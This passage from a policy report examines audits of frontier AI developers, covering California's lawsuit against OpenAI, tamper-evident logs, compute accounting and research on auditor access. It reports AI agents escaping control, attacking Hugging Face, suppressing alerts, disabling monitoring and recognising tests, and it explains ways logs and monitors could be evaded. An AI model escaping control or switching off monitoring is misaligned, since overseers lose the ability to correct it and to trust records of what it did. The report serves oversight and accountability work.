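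As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers who volunteered. A developer that refused to cooperate would have lost its certificate, and with it a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. It would have made auditors more accountable, but it would not have made developers' logs easier to obtain. At federal level, the proposed FRONTIER Act could compel the handover of records, but only if Congress passes it.

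Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising internal controls and outside assessment. The Accord has no legal force. If a signatory refuses to show an auditor its logs, the auditor can complain publicly or resign, but can't ask a court to enforce the Accord.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorneys general can also investigate businesses under general powers that do not depend on any AI law. In October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the Hugging Face attack. If a company refuses to comply with such a subpoena, he can ask a court to order compliance, and a company that defies the order can be punished for contempt.

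On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state claims that this broke California's law against unfair competition and created a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before they attacked Hugging Face. Whether it did so is one of the questions about the company's own conduct that the outside researchers had agreed not to investigate.

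OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It said it had worked extensively and transparently to understand what its models did, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI's lack of transparency leaves the true extent of its violations unknown. A day after the state filed the case, no court had ruled on these claims.

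California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total would be trivial if a court counts each incident as one violation, but it could be much larger if the court counts every customer whom OpenAI misled.

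The case may do more to give the state access to information than to punish OpenAI. If it goes ahead, the state can use the court's discovery process to demand internal messages and logs, and to choose which employees to question under oath. It could then check the claim in its complaint that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a count that came from OpenAI.

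## How far does the evidence carry over to AI developers that hold their own logs?

An outsider checking OpenAI's count of 80 incidents would have to search logs that OpenAI writes and stores. Researchers who study AI audits have mostly asked what auditors can detect and how much access they need, rather than whether the prospect of an audit makes a developer behave better. Deterrence would also be hard to measure, because there are too few frontier developers to assign audits at random and compare the results, and outsiders have been working inside them for only a few months. The case that audits would deter AI developers therefore rests on analogy with audits and inspections of roads, factories, prisons and weapons sites.

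### How AI companies differ from the organisations studied

| Feature | Settings studied | AI developers | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of organisations | Often hundreds | A handful | Stronger, because inspectors can cover them all |
| Frequency of visits | Usually brief and rare | From six days to a continuing presence | Stronger if inspectors stay |
| Physical traces | Gravel, smoke, plutonium | Use of chips and electricity | Weaker, because most decisions leave no physical trace |
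| Volume of records | Often small enough to read | Far too large to read | Stronger for common misconduct, weaker for rare |
| Trade secrets | Seldom important, except at weapons sites | Central to the business | Weaker |
| Sanctions | From embarrassment to prison | Bad publicity and, in the US, small fines | Weaker |
| Outside witnesses | Workers, voters, neighbours | Victims of an agent's attack | Weaker for misconduct that stays inside the company |
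| Recognition of tests | Volkswagen's cars | Some AI models | Weaker |

Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and one, Nvidia, mainly sells chips (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). With so few companies, a regulator could keep inspectors inside every frontier developer at once. In the inspection game, this would make the chance of a visit 100%, so deterrence would depend on whether the inspectors could find a violation and whether anyone punished it.

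Finding enough inspectors may be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, which had more volunteers than its lottery of auditors needed. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says few organisations can do this work on AI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make the pool of inspectors even smaller.

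Even if every company were audited, misconduct could still move to unaudited parts of a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve the best-known model and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. If auditors look only at public models, a developer has a reason to do its most dangerous work on internal ones.

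AI companies also change faster than most inspected organisations. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the time between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen about once every three releases. Developers can also connect a model to a new tool or relax a filter without changing the model itself. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's findings may become misleading within days. Evaluators who stay on site could notice such changes as they happen, unlike a prison inspector who returns after five years.

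Inspectors can usually detect frequent misconduct in a large log by checking a small random sample. If 1% of entries record a certain kind of misconduct, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however long the log is. The same sample would almost certainly miss misconduct recorded in only one entry in a million, so random sampling is a poor way to find a single cover-up.

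American fines are small, with California's law on frontier developers allowing up to $1 million per violation. If an inspection has a 40% chance of leading to that fine, as in the worked example, and a company that is caught also loses what it gained, the fine will deter only violations worth less than about $670,000. Holding back a new model for a few days to finish its safety tests could easily cost more. But developers may be more afraid of losing customers and staff than of the fine, and the EU can impose much larger fines.

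*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that AI models are becoming able to recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue afterwards.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that produces the same code.

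In a tamper-evident log, each entry, such as a developer's record of a safety test, contains the hash of the entry before it.

| Entry | Text | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Safety test of new model begins | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:30 Test stopped because model reached the internet | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 14:00 Manager approves model for staff use | b93a | 40d8 |

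Each hash covers the whole entry, including the hash copied from the previous entry. When the day ends, the developer sends the latest hash, 40d8, to an outsider such as a regulator, who keeps it and notes when it arrived.

A month later, shortly before an inspection, somebody at the company changes entry 2 to "Test passed".

1. The hash of entry 2 changes, say to e512.
2. Entry 3 still contains the old code, b93a, so the two entries no longer match.
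3. The company repairs entry 3 by putting in e512, but this changes the hash of entry 3, say to 91f7.
4. The inspector recalculates the hashes, gets 91f7, and sees that the regulator holds 40d8.

Deleting entry 2 would also change the final hash. But if the company had never sent its final hash to anyone, it could have rebuilt the whole chain without leaving a sign.

The inspector now knows that somebody altered the log but can't recover the original text, because the regulator holds only a hash. For the same reason, the hashes a developer sends reveal practically nothing about how it builds its models, as long as it adds random characters to each entry to prevent guessing. The developer could send a new hash every minute and show the entries only to somebody with a right to see them.

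Such a log would make it easier to punish missing records. In the worked example, inspectors noticed 60% of gaps, and the penalty had to reach about 75 before violators would stop destroying records. If inspectors noticed every gap, a penalty of about 45 would be enough. With the penalty left at 40, the inspection rate needed to deter violations would fall from 39% to 27%. But honest firms would pay more for accidental gaps, an average of 4 per visit instead of 2.4.

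### What the hashes cannot prove

A hash chain protects only what somebody has recorded. If an engineer logged a pass for a test they never ran, the chain would preserve the false entry, and an order that a manager gave by phone would not be in the log at all. A developer could also keep a clean log for inspectors and run its most sensitive model on computers that don't write to it, as some factories keep a second set of books.

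The company can still rewrite entries until it sends the next hash. If it sends one a day, staff have up to a day to agree on a story, but with one a minute they would have to decide to falsify the record almost as soon as something went wrong.

AI agents may interfere with the record as well. According to the Associated Press, California's lawsuit cites an October disclosure by OpenAI that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent switches off the recorder, the chain of hashes stays valid but doesn't show what the agent did next. If the recorder writes a routine entry every minute, inspectors can see when it stopped, but they need another source to find out what happened while it was off.

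### Evidence the developer does not control

Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, which record each customer's use for billing. These records could show how much computing a developer used and when, but not what a model did. Brundage and colleagues propose "compute accounting", in which auditors compare a company's use of computing power with its explanation of what the power was for. As with the accounts at a nuclear plant, hidden use smaller than the margin of error could go unnoticed. If a company has 100,000 chips and the accounts are accurate to 1%, it could run 1,000 chips all year without anyone noticing.

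Compute accounting should be better at exposing a large secret training run than a small one. It could also reveal that a developer's computers were idle during a week when it claimed to be running large-scale tests. But many safety tests use little computing, so skipping one might not visibly change total computing use.

Cloud companies are not always independent of the AI developers they supply. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. A cloud company that has invested in its customer may gain from keeping quiet about the customer's misconduct, just as an employer who pays wages in cash may gain from not reporting them. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so for much of their work no outside supplier has bills to compare with their logs.

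The victims of an AI agent are more likely to speak up. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI says it realised that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI could not have kept that attack secret by editing its own logs, because Hugging Face already knew about it. But victims can report only what they notice, and they will not know that a developer ignored a bad test result or that an agent broke a rule without leaving the company's computers.

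Employees may know about hidden misconduct. But under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, if evaluators are approached by an employee the company has not approved in advance, the evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Still, if an engineer without advance approval wanted to report a manager, the company would hear about the meeting first.

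The dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn makes this more worrying. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, who said former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones. He is in a dispute with OpenAI, so his account of the mood there is not neutral. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for revealing what a company has withheld. The American rewards for exposing fraud against the government are a better precedent than an employer's promise of confidentiality.

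### Keeping logs and punishing gaps

A legislature could require developers to keep records of safety tests and internal agents for several years, as American law requires accountants to keep audit papers. It would also have to specify what developers record, so that they do not simply log less. Customers' conversations are a harder case, because storing them all for years would help some investigations but put a great deal of private information at risk. It therefore makes sense to start with the company's own tests and agents.

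If a company refuses to show a record without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditing standards allow. Honest companies may also refuse, to protect trade secrets, so the inspector could offer to read the record on the company's own premises and computers, which an honest company would have less reason to refuse. An invited evaluator can publish the refusal if the contract allows it, but only a court or regulator can impose a fine.

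### How much access would expose a deception?

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels and try to rule out deliberate deception at the highest. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are forecasts that Brundage and colleagues made in January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Likely to find | Likely to miss | Feasible |
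|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Questions to the model, with a few internal documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in policy | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of tests | Long-running concealment and secret training runs | By mid-2026, with investment |
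| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about the models, and all relevant staff | Most concealment and large secret training runs | Sabotaged monitoring or collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs throughout, unannounced visits, several separate audit teams | Even fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Perhaps late 2027 |

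Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They acknowledge that an audit at that level assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditors. It could deter a manager from publishing only the best test results, because the auditors would repeat a sample of the tests, but it would do much less to deter a company prepared to hide a whole project. Companies should be able to afford higher levels, though some of the technology does not exist yet. Even the cost estimates for the highest levels are small beside the billion dollars that Anthropic alone expects to spend on embedded evaluation over five years.

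These levels are a proposal, and no one has tested whether level 3 auditors would find most concealment. Several of the people who wrote it work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they acknowledge that the cheaper audits can prove little.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal with a narrower question, which is what evaluators need in order to judge whether a model could do serious harm. They separate three kinds of access:

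- **Access to the model** ranges from asking it questions ("black-box") to seeing and changing its internal workings ("white-box"), with partial "grey-box" access in between.
- **Information about the model** includes its training data, its safeguards and the company's own test results.
- **Time** ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days.

Evaluators can have plenty of one kind of access and too little of another. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that more access of each kind would make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, and would stop developers from showing them only the most favourable results. They also propose three overall levels of access to match the standards in the EU's code of practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining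 it.

Goyal and colleagues tested how far one resource can replace another. They trained small programs to act as auditors, then varied each program's size, how many examples it had, and how much of a model it could see.

An experiment by Goyal and colleagues is especially relevant to a company that controls its own evidence. The auditor sent questions to 1,500 simple models that sort inputs into two classes. Sometimes the developer cheated by returning the model's answer to a different question. The researchers scored how well the auditor detected cheating, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. An auditor that saw only the answers scored about 0.5, regardless of how many examples or how much computing power it had. Seeing the model's internal calculations raised the average score by about 0.19.

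More data did not help because the developer controlled all of it. The answers looked plausible on their own, so the auditor needed something to compare them with. In the experiment, the auditor saw internal calculations that came from the same false input as the answer, and could detect the mismatch. A real developer might try to fake those calculations too, although Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder.

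Another experiment tested whether the auditor could tell when a language model was lying. It used four models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves). The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the model's internals, 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and access to one layer. Access to more layers added little on average. But even with the most examples and the most access, the auditor's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when it was tested on kinds of lie it had not been trained on.

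For a third task, measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more examples and more computing power helped much more than seeing inside the model. A regulator checking for discrimination might therefore not need access that a developer considers too sensitive. Goyal and colleagues caution that three tasks cannot represent all audits. The developer's cheating was also simulated, and the main test of lying used models told to lie. The experiments did not include company documents or staff interviews, which would matter more for deciding whether a manager had broken a promise.

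### Checking agreements between governments

Brundage and colleagues propose the highest of the four assurance levels partly for arms control. They consider audits at this level infeasible today, but think the United States and China may eventually need them to check that companies on both sides are following common safety standards. Chips would produce records of what they had run, which inspectors could verify without trusting the chips' owner. Inspectors would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, and several audit teams would work separately so that no single government or supplier could deceive them all.

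An AI agreement would face the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons. Inspectors who see enough to rule out a forbidden training run may also learn how the other side trains its best models. Engineers are trying to reduce this risk with secure enclaves, sealed parts of a chip in which an evaluator can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have so far tried this only on small systems that are not in commercial use. The same chips can run a forbidden project or an ordinary chatbot, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there are.

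### The arguments over access

AI audits are easier to repeat than prison inspections because a company can give two teams the same log and the same model to check separately. Digital records also let outsiders check for omissions, as the Hugging Face investigators did by tracing a random sample of messages. China's city air readings became more accurate after they were sent straight to the central government. But easy copying helps only if the original record is accurate, and some Chinese power plants' automatic readings did not match satellite measurements.

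Sceptics reply that AI audits resemble audits that failed, because the inspected company sets the terms. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team. Reuters saw a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. In Gujarat, auditors whom the plants chose and paid often filed false reports. Doubling the government's own inspections there did little, because most violations had few consequences.

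The comparison with Gujarat is not entirely fair to the AI evaluators. METR takes no money from the companies it examines, and evaluators who publish under their own names have more to lose from a false report than an obscure firm selling cheap certificates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) criticises OpenAI's agreements for falling short of its promise, but still calls the evaluators credible and their investigations valuable. He also notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. That is to its credit, but it also means OpenAI can decline to invite them again. The sceptics' argument about punishment is stronger, since honest evaluators can't deter much if their findings have no consequences.

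Developers argue that opening their systems to outsiders creates dangers of its own. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven, including theft of the model, stolen passwords, and accounts that still work after an evaluation has ended. The report, published by the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts rather than a count of actual leaks. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen, though not by evaluators. Inspections can also leak secrets, as when American intelligence used weapons inspections to spy on Iraq. Charnock and colleagues think a leak by AI evaluators is unlikely, but accept that people who work for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

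These dangers justify secure laptops, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire. They are a weaker reason for letting the company choose the time and depth of an assessment, as the Frontier Model Forum describes, or decide which employees an evaluator may meet. The company can use those choices to shield managers from scrutiny as well as to protect trade secrets. The lie-detection experiment suggests a possible compromise on access to the model itself. One internal layer gave the auditor most of the benefit, so a developer could perhaps show that layer and keep the rest private. A developer would find it much harder to argue that competitors could gain an advantage from knowing whether a promised safety test took place.
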